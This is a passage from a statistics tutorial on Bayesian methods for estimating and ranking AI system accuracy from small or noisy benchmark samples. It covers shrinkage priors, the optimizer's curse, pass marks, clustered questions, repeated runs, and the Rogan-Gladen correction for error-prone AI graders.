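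George, Ročková and colleagues (2015), in *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting*, returned to the question with 377,615 cases from 4,289 hospitals, which had between 1 and 2,782 cases each. The original model estimated that the small hospitals' own effects were close to average. George and colleagues ask, "Is this a discovery or an assumption?" and answer that "it is a mistake". No single small hospital has enough patients to show that the model is wrong, but the small hospitals have plenty when their data are combined.

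This suggests checking any shrinkage method by sorting the groups by a known feature, such as size, and comparing the total of the predictions for each class of group with new results. An evaluator may be unable to tell whether the estimate for one five-question topic is too high, but could find that estimates for 100 such topics are too high on average. Estimates for small benchmark topics could well be too high, since a topic may have few questions because it is obscure, and obscure topics may be harder.

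One argument against using volume in a public rating is that it lowers the rating of a good small hospital because of what happened at other small hospitals. But shrinking toward a common national mean also bases a small hospital's rating mainly on the records of others, and on average it is less accurate. The more accurate prediction seems preferable for a patient choosing where to go, whether or not low volume itself causes the deaths. A hospital contesting a penalty might reasonably want a rating based more on its own patients. Silber and colleagues themselves urged care in reporting results from models that include hospital characteristics. *Improving The Accuracy Of Hospital Quality Ratings* (2020) reports that a white paper commissioned by Medicare's administrators and a committee of statistical societies recommended that developers consider shrinkage targets based on such characteristics.

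### Prior means that depend on known features

The most direct remedy is to let the prior mean vary with whatever predicts accuracy. George and colleagues made the mean hospital effect a linear function of the logarithm of volume. The fitted slope was −0.106 (95% credible interval −0.116 to −0.096), so for similar patients, the odds of death at a typical hospital with 10 cases are about 1.6 times those at one with 1,000. The original model is the special case with a slope of zero, which the data clearly ruled out. More flexible versions that also included staffing and the ability to perform heart procedures improved the predictions further.

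An evaluator can estimate a separate m for each topic from its difficulty, its size or the system's results elsewhere, and keep a common k. Fogliato and colleagues' regression does much the same. However, each added feature needs another coefficient estimated from the same limited set of groups, and a regression on six topics could easily fit noise.

### When the prior and the data conflict

Sometimes no known feature explains why a system differs from the others. Suppose the previous version of a model got 80 of 100 questions right, and the evaluator uses Beta(80, 20) as the prior for the new version. If the new version gets only 3 of its first 10 answers right, the data conflict with the prior, under which the beta-binomial probability of a score of 3 or lower is only 0.15%. The posterior mean is still 0.75, because the prior counts as 100 answers.

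A discounted prior keeps the mean but reduces the strength. Counting each old answer as a tenth of a new one turns Beta(80, 20) into Beta(8, 2). A mixture prior, such as 80% Beta(80, 20) and 20% uniform, reduces the influence of the old results if they fit the new score badly.

| Prior | 8 of 10 correct | 6 of 10 correct | 3 of 10 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full strength, Beta(80, 20) | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
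| Discounted, Beta(8, 2) | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Mixture, 80% Beta(80, 20) and 20% uniform | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.36 |

The discounted prior has the same weight whatever the score, so it loses some precision when the versions are alike and still pulls the estimate too far toward the old results when the versions differ greatly. The mixture adjusts the weight of the old results to the score, giving them 93% after 8 correct answers out of 10 and 6% after 3 out of 10. It adapts less reliably with very few answers. After one correct answer out of three, the old results still have 61% of the weight, although the score is far below 80%.

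Heavy-tailed priors work on a similar principle. George and colleagues suggest replacing the bell curve with a distribution that gives extreme hospitals more probability. Wolbers and colleagues use a "horseshoe" prior, which pulls most effects strongly toward zero but lets a few stay large if the data support them. Neither prior could have reliably corrected the prediction for Clemente, because 45 at-bats were too few to show that he was exceptional.

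The evaluator must also choose the discount and the mixture's starting weight, and a single new score is not enough to determine either. Records of how accuracy changed between earlier versions can guide both choices. Without such records, a prior strength of a few answers is a cautious choice, like the 2 and 4 that Ergun's and Shan's teams used.

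## Rankings, thresholds and averages of shrunken estimates

Evaluators usually estimate accuracy in order to rank systems, pick one, or decide whether one is good enough. The posterior mean minimizes the expected squared error for each system separately, but it is not necessarily the right number for all of these purposes.

### When shrinkage changes a ranking

If every system has the same number of graded answers and the same prior, shrinkage never changes the order. The posterior mean is (s + a)/(n + k), and only s differs between systems, so more correct answers always give a higher estimate. Shrinkage does make the gaps between systems smaller.

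With unequal numbers of answers, the order can change. Suppose one system gets two out of two and another gets 17 out of 20.

| Estimate | 2 of 2 | 17 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw proportion | 1.000 | 0.850 |
| Posterior mean, Jeffreys' prior | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| Posterior mean, uniform prior | 0.750 | 0.818 |

The second record is equivalent to the first plus 18 more answers, 15 of them correct, which is a score of 15/18, or 0.833. Adding these answers moves the estimate toward 0.833. Under the uniform prior, the estimate after the first two answers is 0.75, so the extra answers raise it and the longer record ranks higher. Under Jeffreys' prior, the estimate is already exactly 15/18, so the records tie. If the prior mean is 0.833 or higher, two out of two ranks higher however strong the prior is.

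Ranking by the probability of being the better system can give yet another order. Under Jeffreys' prior the two means are equal, but the system with two out of two has about a 61% chance of being more accurate, because its posterior is concentrated near 1 with a long tail below. Under the uniform prior its chance is 44%. Lee (2026), in *The Geometry of Informativeness*, notes the same problem in multi-school education trials, where raw estimates, posterior means and expected ranks can all order the schools differently when some schools' results are more precise than others'.

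The choice of prior therefore affects a ranking more when sample sizes are unequal. In the earlier mathematics example, trigonometry (5 of 5) ranked above algebra (34 of 40) with the prior fitted by moments, but below it with the prior fitted by marginal likelihood.

Unequal samples also give developers on public leaderboards an incentive to adjust how many answers they submit. With a uniform prior, a system that scores 90% gets an estimate of 0.833 after ten answers and 0.892 after 100, so its developer gains by submitting more. The developer of a system that scores 10% gains by submitting fewer. An organiser can avoid this by grading the same number of answers for every system.

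### A separate prior for each question

The estimates above use one prior for each system's overall accuracy. Hariri and colleagues, who presented their framework at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, use a separate prior for each question, uniform by default. If a model answers a question N times and gets it right s times, the estimate for that question is (s + 1)/(N + 2). Averaging over all the questions gives

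estimate = (N × A + 1)/(N + 2)

where A is the raw proportion over all questions and runs.

Suppose a model gets 27 of 30 questions right in a single run. The estimate is 2/3 for each question it got right and 1/3 for each one it got wrong, so the average is (27 × 2/3 + 3 × 1/3)/30, or 63%. The uncertainty formula in Hariri and colleagues' algorithm gives a standard deviation of 0.043, which makes the 95% interval about 55% to 72%. A single uniform prior on overall accuracy gives an estimate of 28/32, or 87.5%, with an interval from 74% to 96%.

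The figure is low because each uniform prior counts as two imaginary answers, one of them correct. The 30 priors therefore add 60 imaginary answers, 30 of them correct, to the 30 real answers, 27 of them correct. The combined accuracy is (27 + 30)/(30 + 60), which is again 63%.

The two methods estimate slightly different quantities. Hariri and colleagues estimate the model's average success probability on these 30 questions, which is the score it would approach if the runs were repeated indefinitely. The single-prior method treats the questions as a random sample and estimates accuracy over the pool they came from. The sample may be easier or harder than the pool, but that can't explain the 24-percentage-point gap between the estimates.

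The gap comes from treating the 30 probabilities as independent. Under that assumption, getting 29 questions right is no evidence about the thirtieth. The assumption also implies a strong belief about the average, even though each prior is flat. The average of 30 independent uniform probabilities falls between 0.40 and 0.60 about 95% of the time, and the chance of 27 or more correct answers in one run is about 4 in a million. An evaluator who sees such a score should doubt the prior. A hierarchical model avoids the problem because it gives the questions a shared, unknown prior mean, so success on some raises the estimate for the rest.

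More runs reduce the effect of the separate priors. If the raw score stays at 90%, the estimate rises as follows.

| Runs per question (N) | Estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 63% |
| 4 | 77% |
| 10 | 83% |
| 80 | 89% |

More questions do not reduce this bias, because each new question adds two more imaginary answers. A model that gets 270 of 300 questions right in one run still has an estimate of 63%, which is almost certainly too low, even though the interval has narrowed to 61–66%.

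Shrinkage doesn't change the rankings in the paper. Every model there answers the same questions the same number of times, so the estimate is the same increasing function of the raw average A for all of them. Hariri and colleagues prove that ranking by the estimate and ranking by A give the same order. The orders can differ if N, the number of runs, varies between models. A model that scores 90% in a single run would have an estimate of 63% and rank below one that scores 70% over 80 runs, whose estimate would be 70%.

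The separate priors do affect how sure an evaluator should be of the order. Hariri and colleagues divide the difference between two estimates by its standard deviation and use the normal distribution to convert the result to a probability. For scores of 27 and 21 out of 30 in one run, this gives 86% confidence that the first model is better, compared with about 97% when each model's overall accuracy has a uniform prior.

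### Ranking results on mathematics benchmarks

Hariri and colleagues tested their rankings on competition problems from AIME 2024, AIME 2025, and the 2025 Harvard-MIT (HMMT) and Brown University (BrUMO) contests. They ran each model 80 times per question and used the ranking after all 80 runs as the reference. They then resampled the runs and measured how closely rankings from fewer runs agreed with the reference, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

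With ten runs, τ was above 0.90 on all four benchmarks. Rankings by pass@k agreed less well with the reference at every number of runs. Hariri and colleagues also counted how many runs it took for the order of 11 models to match the reference and stay there. Their method took 44 runs on average on HMMT and 27 on BrUMO, while the best version of pass@k took about 70 and 49. On AIME 2025, the order often had not settled after 80 runs.

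The results support ranking models by averages rather than by pass@k, but they give no evidence for the uniform prior, since the raw average produces the same rankings. The design of the comparison also favours averaging, because the reference order is based on averages. A model that occasionally solves a few hard problems may deserve a higher rank by pass@k than by average accuracy.

The order of the models was still quite uncertain after 80 runs. When Hariri and colleagues gave neighbouring models the same rank unless they could tell them apart with 95% confidence, 20 models had only 11 distinct ranks on AIME 2025 and 14 on HMMT and BrUMO. Two simulated models with average success rates of 60.8% and 62.1% on 30 questions were ranked correctly 84% of the time after 80 runs. Reaching 95% took 199 runs, or nearly 6,000 graded answers per model. These figures assume that repeated runs are independent.

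The paper also recommends the simpler rule of declaring no winner while two credible intervals overlap. This rule is much stricter than it looks, because if two estimates have the same standard deviation, their 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the confidence in the order reaches 99.7%. An evaluator who wants 95% confidence should instead calculate the probability that one accuracy is higher than the other.

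### The optimizer's curse

Suppose 20 systems all have a true accuracy of 0.7 and each answers ten questions. The highest score averages 94%, and there is a 44% chance that at least one system gets a perfect score. Each system's raw proportion is an unbiased estimate of its accuracy, but the highest of the 20 is biased upward because selecting it favors lucky results.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this effect and showed that anyone who takes estimates at face value and chooses the highest should expect disappointment. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected a simulation in that paper that had understated the effect. With three equally good options, the estimate for the chosen one is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error. This falls to 0.54 if the true values are one standard deviation apart (the original paper gave 0.22) and to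 0.21 if they are two apart. The effect also grows with the number of options. *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a textbook calculation of about two standard deviations for 30 equally good options.

*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, argues that the optimizer isn't making bad decisions, but that a naive estimate of what they will yield is too optimistic. When all systems have the same sample size and prior, shrinkage picks the same system as the raw proportion and changes only the forecast of how well it will do.

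Smith and Winkler's remedy is to use posterior means. A posterior mean is the average of p given all the graded answers, and those answers already determine which system came top. Learning that a system came top therefore gives no reason to lower its posterior mean further. But this argument assumes that the systems' true accuracies are spread out as the prior describes. Smith and Winkler say that a proper adjustment requires knowing the uncertainty in both the estimates and the true values.

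In the example, the true accuracies are all 0.70, so even a prior with that mean leaves some of the bias unless it is infinitely strong. The two default priors leave more bias. The table gives the average estimate for the top scorer.

| Prior | Average estimate for the top scorer |
|---|---|
| None (raw proportion) | 0.94 |
| Jeffreys' | 0.90 |
| Uniform | 0.87 |
| Beta(7, 3) | 0.82 |
| Beta(70, 30) | 0.72 |

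The uniform prior still overstates the winner's accuracy by 17 percentage points. After a perfect score, its 95% credible interval starts at 0.715, just above the true accuracy, so the winner's interval excludes the true value 44% of the time instead of 5%.

If the 20 true accuracies are drawn from a uniform distribution, the best raw score averages 98.3%. With a uniform prior, the winner's posterior mean averages 90.3%, which equals the average true accuracy of the winning systems. A prior that is too strong, such as Beta(5, 5), would underestimate the winner's accuracy, at 74% on average.

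The winner is not always the best system. For experiments that compare several treatments, *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) measures the overestimate against both the true value of the chosen option and the true value of the best option. The difference between these true values is the regret, the loss from not choosing the best option. With 20 uniformly distributed accuracies, the best system averages 95.2%. The winner's raw score is 8.1 points above its own accuracy and 3.1 points above the best system's, so the regret is 5.0 points. The posterior mean is the right forecast for the chosen system, but it is 5 points too low as an estimate of the best accuracy available.

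Berman and colleagues found in simulations that no correction was best for every purpose. Uncorrected estimates did best when the treatments differed greatly. When the treatments were similar, cross-fitting, which uses separate parts of the data to pick a winner and to estimate its value, was the least biased method. Uncorrected estimates were best for choosing the winner, because splitting the data leaves less for making that choice.

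It is often simpler to grade new answers from the chosen system. The score on the new answers alone is unbiased whatever the prior, though with only ten answers its standard error is about 14 points when the accuracy is 0.7. Including the original winning answers in the raw proportion would bring back part of the bias. An evaluator can also fit the prior to all 20 scores. If the scores vary no more than they would by chance, the fitted prior will be very strong and will pull the winner's estimate most of the way back to the average.

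Even a well-fitted prior is right only on average. Hoff and Tokdar (2025), in *Selective and marginal selective inference for exceptional groups*, imagine a study that uses a sample of test scores to single out an underperforming school. A county superintendent may only care that the intervals are right on average over the schools the study might select, but the selected school's staff want to know how reliable the interval is when their school is the one selected. Hoff and Tokdar prove, for normally distributed data, that guaranteeing the stated coverage whichever group is selected requires intervals with infinite expected width. Their own method offers a weaker guarantee, using the other groups' results to come close to the stated coverage over a plausible range of values.

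### Pass marks

Suppose a hospital will use a system only if its accuracy exceeds 0.9, and the system gets ten out of ten. With a uniform prior, the posterior mean is 0.917, which is above the pass mark. But the posterior probability that p exceeds 0.9 is

1 − 0.9^11 = 0.69

so there is a 31% chance that the system falls short. The mean does not show how much of the posterior lies on each side of the mark.

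A second system, with 109 correct answers out of 118, has the same posterior mean of 0.917. Which of the two is more likely to pass depends on the pass mark.

| Record | Posterior mean | Probability that p > 0.9 | Probability that p > 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 0.917 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| 109 of 118 | 0.917 | 0.76 | 0.08 |

With the longer record, the evaluator can be more confident that accuracy is a little above 0.9 and can nearly rule out 0.95, but can't settle either question with the short record.

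How high the probability should be depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Suppose approving a system that falls short costs C, and rejecting one that is good enough costs R. Approval has the lower expected cost when the probability that p exceeds the mark is greater than

C/(C + R)

If a wrong approval is four times as bad as a wrong rejection, the required probability is 0.8. Ten correct answers out of ten are not enough to reach it, and the system needs 15 out of 15. For a required probability of 0.95, it needs 28 out of 28. When the probability is close to the required value, grading a few more answers may be better than risking either mistake.

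These probabilities are more sensitive to the prior than the posterior mean is. After ten correct answers out of ten, switching from the uniform prior to Jeffreys' prior raises the mean only from 0.917 to 0.955, but it raises the probability that accuracy exceeds 0.9 from 0.69 to 0.86. If passing requires a probability of at least 0.8, the switch changes a fail to a pass. An evaluator who sets a pass mark should therefore fix the prior before seeing the answers, because a prior chosen afterwards can determine the result.

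The posterior mean is enough for some decisions. Suppose each correct answer saves a company $1 and each wrong answer costs it $9. The company breaks even at an accuracy of 0.9, and its expected gain depends only on the posterior mean because the gain per answer is linear in p. At a posterior mean of 0.917, the company can expect to gain about 17 cents per answer, despite the 31% chance that the system's accuracy is below break-even. The hospital's case is different because its loss jumps at the pass mark. A system at 0.89 counts as a failure and one at 0.91 as a success, although they make nearly the same number of errors. A sharp pass mark misrepresents the harm if that harm comes from individual errors.

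Evaluators can also report probabilities instead of a verdict. In *Evaluating Organizational Effectiveness in Multi-Site Randomized Trials via Bayesian Hierarchical Modeling*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a trial of Job Corps, an American programme that trains disadvantaged young people at about 100 centres. For each centre, they give the posterior probabilities that its effectiveness falls in the lower, middle or upper tier, after adjusting for local conditions. An official deciding whether to renew a contract can then distinguish a centre that is almost certainly in the lower tier from one that is only slightly more likely to be there than in the middle.

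### Too little spread

Posterior means are also a poor guide to how many systems are very good or very bad. Suppose the true accuracies follow the Beta(a, b) prior and each system has n graded answers. Then

variance of the posterior means = n/(n + k) × variance of the true accuracies

variance of the raw proportions = (n + k)/n × variance of the true accuracies

Raw proportions vary more than the true accuracies because of sampling noise, while posterior means vary less because shrinkage overcorrects for that noise. The variance missing from the posterior means is the average variance of the individual posteriors. With a Beta(8, 2) prior and ten answers per estimate, the raw proportions have twice the variance of the true accuracies, and the posterior means have half the variance of the true accuracies.

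This matters when someone counts the systems above or below a threshold. The table gives the expected counts for 1,000 systems whose accuracies follow Beta(8, 2), with ten graded answers per system.

| | Above 0.9 | Below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracies | 225 | 20 |
| Raw proportions | 211 | 40 |
| Posterior means | 0 | 1 |

No posterior mean can exceed 0.9 here, because even a perfect score gives 18/20. An evaluator who counted posterior means would conclude that none of the systems is more than 90% accurate, when more than a fifth are. The number of raw scores above 0.9 is nearly right, but only by luck, and the number below 0.5 is twice what it should be.

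Louis proved in 1984 that posterior means vary too little when the data and the prior are both normal, and Ghosh extended the result to other distributions in 1992. *Bayesian Decision-theoretic Methods for Parameter Ensembles with Application to Epidemiology* (2011) explains that the theorem compares the spread of the posterior means with the spread of true values implied by the evaluator's own posterior. If the prior is wrong, the means can still vary more than the true values. For example, the 20 systems that all had an accuracy of 0.7 have different posterior means under a uniform prior.

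Louis's correction stretches the posterior means away from their average until they have the right variance:

corrected estimate = average + ω × (posterior mean − average)

ω² = 1 + (average posterior variance)/(variance of the posterior means)

If the prior is right and every system has n answers, ω is close to √((n + k)/n). The raw proportion then gets a weight of √(n/(n + k)) instead of n/(n + k), which still shrinks the estimates, but less. In the example, ω is about 1.41 and the estimate after a perfect score rises from 0.90 to 0.94. The counts become 211 above 0.9 and 15 below 0.5, much closer to the true counts, but the individual estimates get slightly worse, with a root mean squared error of 0.092 instead of 0.085.

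The correction matches only the mean and the variance, so it can do badly when the true accuracies are skewed. It also uses the same ω for every system, which gives poor estimates when some have many more answers than others. If most systems have ten answers but one has 100 correct out of 100, that system's posterior mean is 0.982, and multiplying its distance from the mean by 1.41 gives an impossible accuracy of 1.06.

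Shen and Louis (1998), in *Triple‐goal estimates in two‐stage hierarchical models*, aimed for estimates that are reasonably good for three purposes: estimating each system individually, ranking the systems, and estimating the overall distribution. No set of estimates can be the best for all three. Their method first averages the posterior distributions of all the systems, which gives the best estimate of the overall distribution. It then ranks the systems by their expected rank and assigns them evenly spaced quantiles of the averaged distribution in that order. With five systems, the lowest gets the 10% quantile, the next the 30% quantile, and so on up to 90%.

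Short tests produce many ties, which are a problem for this method. In the example, about 211 of the 1,000 systems have perfect scores, and the data provide no basis for ranking one above another. Giving each a different quantile would assign accuracies from about 0.9 to nearly 1 to systems with identical records. The method also relies heavily on the prior, because the averaged distribution takes the prior's shape when there are few answers. *Prediction of Ordered Random Effects in a Simple Small Area Model* (2009) describes the method as not robust for this reason.

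The spread is harder to judge from a single summary when sample sizes differ. Lee calls the factor n/(n + k) the reliability of an estimate, the share of its variance that reflects real differences. Lee studies an index that averages reliabilities on the log-odds scale. For a shared Beta prior, this is equivalent to using the geometric mean of the sample sizes. By this index, ten systems with 20 answers each are as informative as five with 4 answers each and five with 100, although the second design uses 520 answers instead of 200. With k = 10, the reliability is 0.67 for every system in the first design. In the second, it is 0.29 for the five systems with 4 answers and 0.91 for the rest, so the posterior means of those five will cluster near the prior mean even if their true accuracies vary as much as those of the other five.

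An evaluator who only wants to know how many systems exceed 0.9 does not need corrected estimates. The expected number is the sum of the systems' posterior probabilities of exceeding 0.9. If the prior is right, this sum averages 225 in the example, even though no system has a posterior mean above 0.9. A perfect score adds 0.58 to the sum, and a score of nine out of ten adds 0.29.

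## Dependent questions, repeated runs and grading errors

The simple Beta update treats every grade as a correct and independent observation of the accuracy being estimated. Related questions, repeated runs and grading mistakes all violate this assumption. No choice of the prior parameters a and b corrects for them, so each problem needs a larger statistical model.

### Questions that succeed or fail together

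Reading tests often include several questions about each passage. A system that misunderstands a passage will probably get most of the questions about it wrong, so we learn less from a second question about the same passage than from a question about a new one.

Let ρ be the correlation between two answers about the same passage. It is 0 if the answers are independent and 1 if they are always both right or both wrong. In a group of c questions, each answer is correlated with c − 1 others, which raises the variance of the raw proportion to

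p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (c − 1)ρ]

A smaller number of independent answers would have the same variance. That number is

effective sample size = n/[1 + (c − 1)ρ]

Forty questions in groups of five with ρ = 0.5 therefore count as 40/3, or about 13, independent questions. With ρ = 1 they would count as eight, one per passage.

Suppose a system gets 32 of the 40 right. The simple update with a uniform prior gives a posterior mean of 0.79 and a standard deviation of 0.06. A rough correction is to divide the counts of right and wrong answers by 3 before updating, which gives a mean of 0.76 and a standard deviation of 0.11. This correction requires a value for ρ, which the evaluator usually has to estimate from the same few passages.

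Bowyer and colleagues use a model that estimates the dependence and the accuracy together. It gives each passage t its own accuracy, p_t, drawn from a Beta distribution centred on the overall accuracy p:

p ~ Beta(1, 1), d ~ Gamma(1, 1)

p_t ~ Beta(dp, d(1 − p))

Here d is the strength of the prior on each passage's accuracy. The correlation ρ between two answers about the same passage is 1/(d + 1), so d = 1 gives ρ = 0.5.

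The number correct on each passage then has a beta-binomial distribution with hyperparameters dp and d(1 − p). The posterior of p has no simple formula, so Bowyer and colleagues approximate it by simulation. They draw 10,000 pairs of p and d from their priors and weight each pair by the product of the probabilities it gives to the observed passage scores. They then resample the values of p in proportion to those weights and take the middle 95% of the resampled values as the credible interval.

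Suppose the 32 correct answers come from eight passages with scores of 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 4, 2 and 1 out of 5. The clustered model gives a posterior mean of about 0.77 and a standard deviation of about 0.1. The non-Bayesian alternative is a clustered standard error, which sums the deviations from the overall accuracy within each passage before squaring them. It gives 0.11, compared with 0.06 from the textbook formula.

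The two clustered methods agree in this example, but the clustered standard error is unreliable when there are few passages. It is zero if there is only one passage or every passage has the same score. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations with grouped questions, intervals based on the clustered standard error had the wrong coverage in small samples, and only the clustered Beta model had the right coverage at every sample size.

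Its coverage stayed close to the stated level in tests that changed the distribution of true accuracies or fixed the accuracy. However, the fixed-accuracy tests still drew d from the model's Gamma(1, 1) prior. That prior favors strong dependence, giving ρ a 63% chance of exceeding 0.5 and about a 1 in 8,000 chance of being below 0.1. If a test's questions are nearly independent, the model's intervals will probably be too wide until there are enough passages to outweigh the prior. An evaluator who expects weak dependence should use a prior that gives larger values of d more probability.

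### Many runs of a few questions

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer a question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. If an evaluator runs ten questions 20 times each, there are 200 grades but only ten questions. A Beta update that treats the 200 grades as independent would give a posterior that is far too narrow for the system's accuracy on new questions.

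Let p_i be the system's probability of answering question i correctly. Two kinds of variation affect the average score:

- B, the variance of p_i between questions, which is large when some questions are much harder than others
- W, the average of p_i(1 − p_i), which measures the randomness within a question from run to run

The two add up to p(1 − p), the variance of one answer to a randomly chosen question. For Q questions with R runs each,

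variance of the average score = B/Q + W/(QR)

More runs reduce only the second term. An evaluator who wants to estimate accuracy on new questions can reduce the first term only by adding questions. The first term drops out if the evaluator wants to estimate accuracy on these particular questions, because they are then no longer treated as a sample.

The table shows both standard errors for p = 0.8 when B and W are equal, at 0.08 each.

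| Questions × runs | Grades | Standard error, new questions | Standard error, same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 1 | 10 | 0.126 | 0.089 |
| 10 × 20 | 200 | 0.092 | 0.020 |
| 50 × 4 | 200 | 0.045 | 0.020 |
| 200 × 1 | 200 | 0.028 | 0.020 |

The effective sample size formula gives the same result if we treat the runs of one question as a group. With c = 20 runs per question and ρ = 0.5, the 200 grades count as 19 independent answers, and more runs of the same questions could not raise this above 20. Repeated runs are still worthwhile if they are easy to get and new questions are hard to get, but a new question always adds more information about accuracy than another run of an old one.

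Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues make the same distinction between old and new questions in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards agency NIST. They report that regression models with separate terms for such sources of variation give estimates of accuracy on new questions similar to those from simpler averages, but measure the uncertainty more efficiently. The regressions rest on more assumptions, some of which evaluators can check against the data.

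### Repeated runs on fixed prompts

Longjohn, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, study how responses to the same prompt vary. They generate several responses to each prompt and give each prompt its own Beta prior, as Hariri's team did for mathematics questions. In one case study, an AI judge compared two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, on 80 prompts. When the models always chose their most probable next word, the judge preferred GPT-4o mini's response on 41 of the 80.

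With random generation and up to 50 responses per prompt, the 95% credible interval for the average probability of preferring GPT-4o mini was 51% to 53%. This interval applies only to the benchmark's 80 prompts, as Longjohn and colleagues acknowledge. If the probability varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.3, an interval for the average over new prompts of the same kind would be about 13 points wide.

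Sometimes the fixed prompts themselves matter. The other case study used 100 harmful requests that a model should refuse. GPT-4o mini refused 98 of them when it always chose the most probable next word. After 50 random responses to each request, the most likely number of requests with a refusal probability above 95% was 94, and at least one of the others almost never got a refusal. A developer can act on this result without knowing how the model would respond to new prompts.

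It takes many runs to show that a prompt's refusal rate exceeds such a strict threshold. Longjohn and colleagues used Jeffreys' prior for each prompt. With that prior, the posterior probability that the refusal rate exceeds 95% is only 69% after 10 refusals out of 10, so ten runs per prompt could not have shown that nearly all the prompts were safe. The probability rises to 98% after 50 refusals out of 50.

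They also tried choosing, at each step, the prompt whose result was expected to reduce the uncertainty most. This saved runs in the comparison of two models but gave no clear advantage for refusals, where most prompts behaved alike.

### HiBayES and nested data

Test results often have several levels, with runs nested in questions, questions in topics and topics in domains. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework from the UK AI Security Institute for modelling these levels together. Each level has its own distribution, and estimates for small groups shrink toward the average of the level above.

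One of their examples uses GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents. They ran four models from 2024 and 2025, two of them at several levels of reasoning effort, with about ten runs per task in each setting, for a total of 11,650 graded attempts. On most tasks the attempts either all passed or all failed. If that were true of every task, ρ would be 1, and ten runs of 165 tasks would count as 165 answers instead of 1,650.

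A binomial model that gives every task of the same type the same success probability cannot explain why so many tasks had success rates of 0% or 100%. Luettgau and colleagues therefore drew each task's probability from a Beta distribution whose mean depended on the AI model, the difficulty level, the reasoning effort and the task. The UK AI Security Institute reports that this beta-binomial model fitted the data better.

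A follow-up, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, compared the framework with three simpler methods, including the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of results instead of single answers. When the amount of data changed, the hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of reasoning effort moved a quarter as much as the bootstrap's. Stable estimates can still be inaccurate, since a strong prior also produces stability, but the comparison suggests that the bootstrap is a poor choice when there are few groups.

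Luettgau and colleagues' framework treats two systems as equivalent if the narrower credible interval lies entirely inside the wider one, but this rule is unsafe in small samples. With uniform priors, 7 correct answers out of 10 give an interval from 0.39 to 0.89, which contains the interval for 80 out of 100, from 0.71 to 0.87. These systems would count as equivalent under the rule, although the first could easily be 20 points less accurate. To support a claim of equivalence, an evaluator should calculate the posterior probability that the difference in accuracy is small.

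### When the grader makes mistakes

Suppose a grader passes 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. A system with a true accuracy of 0.95 then has an expected pass rate of

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.865

Grading more answers does not bring the estimate closer to the true accuracy of 0.95. After 865 passes out of 1,000, the simple Beta update gives a 95% interval from about 0.84 to 0.89, well below the true value.

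In general, let t be the share of right answers that the grader passes and f the share of wrong answers that it passes. Statisticians call t the sensitivity and 1 − f the specificity. The expected pass rate is

q = tp + f(1 − p) = f + (t − f)p

For this grader, q = 0.2 + 0.7p, so every pass rate lies between 0.2 and 0.9. The grader underrates systems with accuracy above 0.67 and overrates those below it. It also shrinks a 10-point difference in accuracy between two systems to a 7-point difference in pass rate.

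Solving for p gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

p = (q − f)/(t − f)

A pass rate of 0.865 becomes 0.665/0.7 = 0.95, as it should. The correction requires t to be greater than f, which means the grader must be better than chance.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes running statistics directly on raw AI grades as the status quo in AI evaluation. Several recent papers have studied the correction as AI graders have replaced people. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested it in simulations with t = 0.9 and f = 0.3. Each simulation had 1,000 answers graded only by AI and 200 more graded by both AI and people. Intervals based on the raw pass rate almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few accuracies where the grader's two kinds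 of error nearly cancelled out. Corrected intervals contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time, whatever that accuracy was.

### Instability in small samples

The correction divides by t − f, which also magnifies the noise in the pass rate. For the grader with t = 90% and f = 20%, the standard error grows by a factor of 1/0.7, or about 1.4. For a grader that passes 60% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, it grows by a factor of 10. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that intervals can widen sharply when this denominator is small.

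With few answers, the corrected estimate often falls below 0 or above 1, which is impossible for an accuracy. Suppose the grader with the 90% and 20% rates marks ten answers from the system with p = 0.95.

| Passes out of 10 | Chance | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23% | 1.14 |
| 9 | 37% | 1.00 |
| 8 or fewer | 40% | 0.86 or lower |

The estimate is 1 or more in 60% of such samples. Capping it at 1 makes it a valid accuracy but again implies that the system is perfect.

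The formula also fails when the grader reports no faults. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studies AI judges that look for faults in the conversations of customer-transaction agents. The judge found only about a fifth of the known fault patterns, and in the main batch it reported no faults. If the judge never raises false alarms, the formula gives a corrected fault rate of zero for that batch, however many faults the judge missed. The paper concludes that a report of no faults cannot bound the true rate without independent human data.

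With such data, a report of no faults does contain some information. If we knew that a judge caught 20% of faulty conversations and it flagged none of 100 independent conversations, the upper 95% bound on the fault rate would be about 15%, five times the bound from a perfect judge. The paper's figure of one fifth cannot be used to calculate this bound because it counts types of fault instead of individual cases.

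### Measuring the grader

The evaluator rarely knows t and f. The usual way to estimate them is with a calibration set, a collection of answers graded by both the AI grader and people, whose grades count as the truth. If the set has m₁ right answers and m₀ wrong ones, Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected estimate as

[q(1 − q)/n + p² × t(1 − t)/m₁ + (1 − p)² × f(1 − f)/m₀]/(t − f)²

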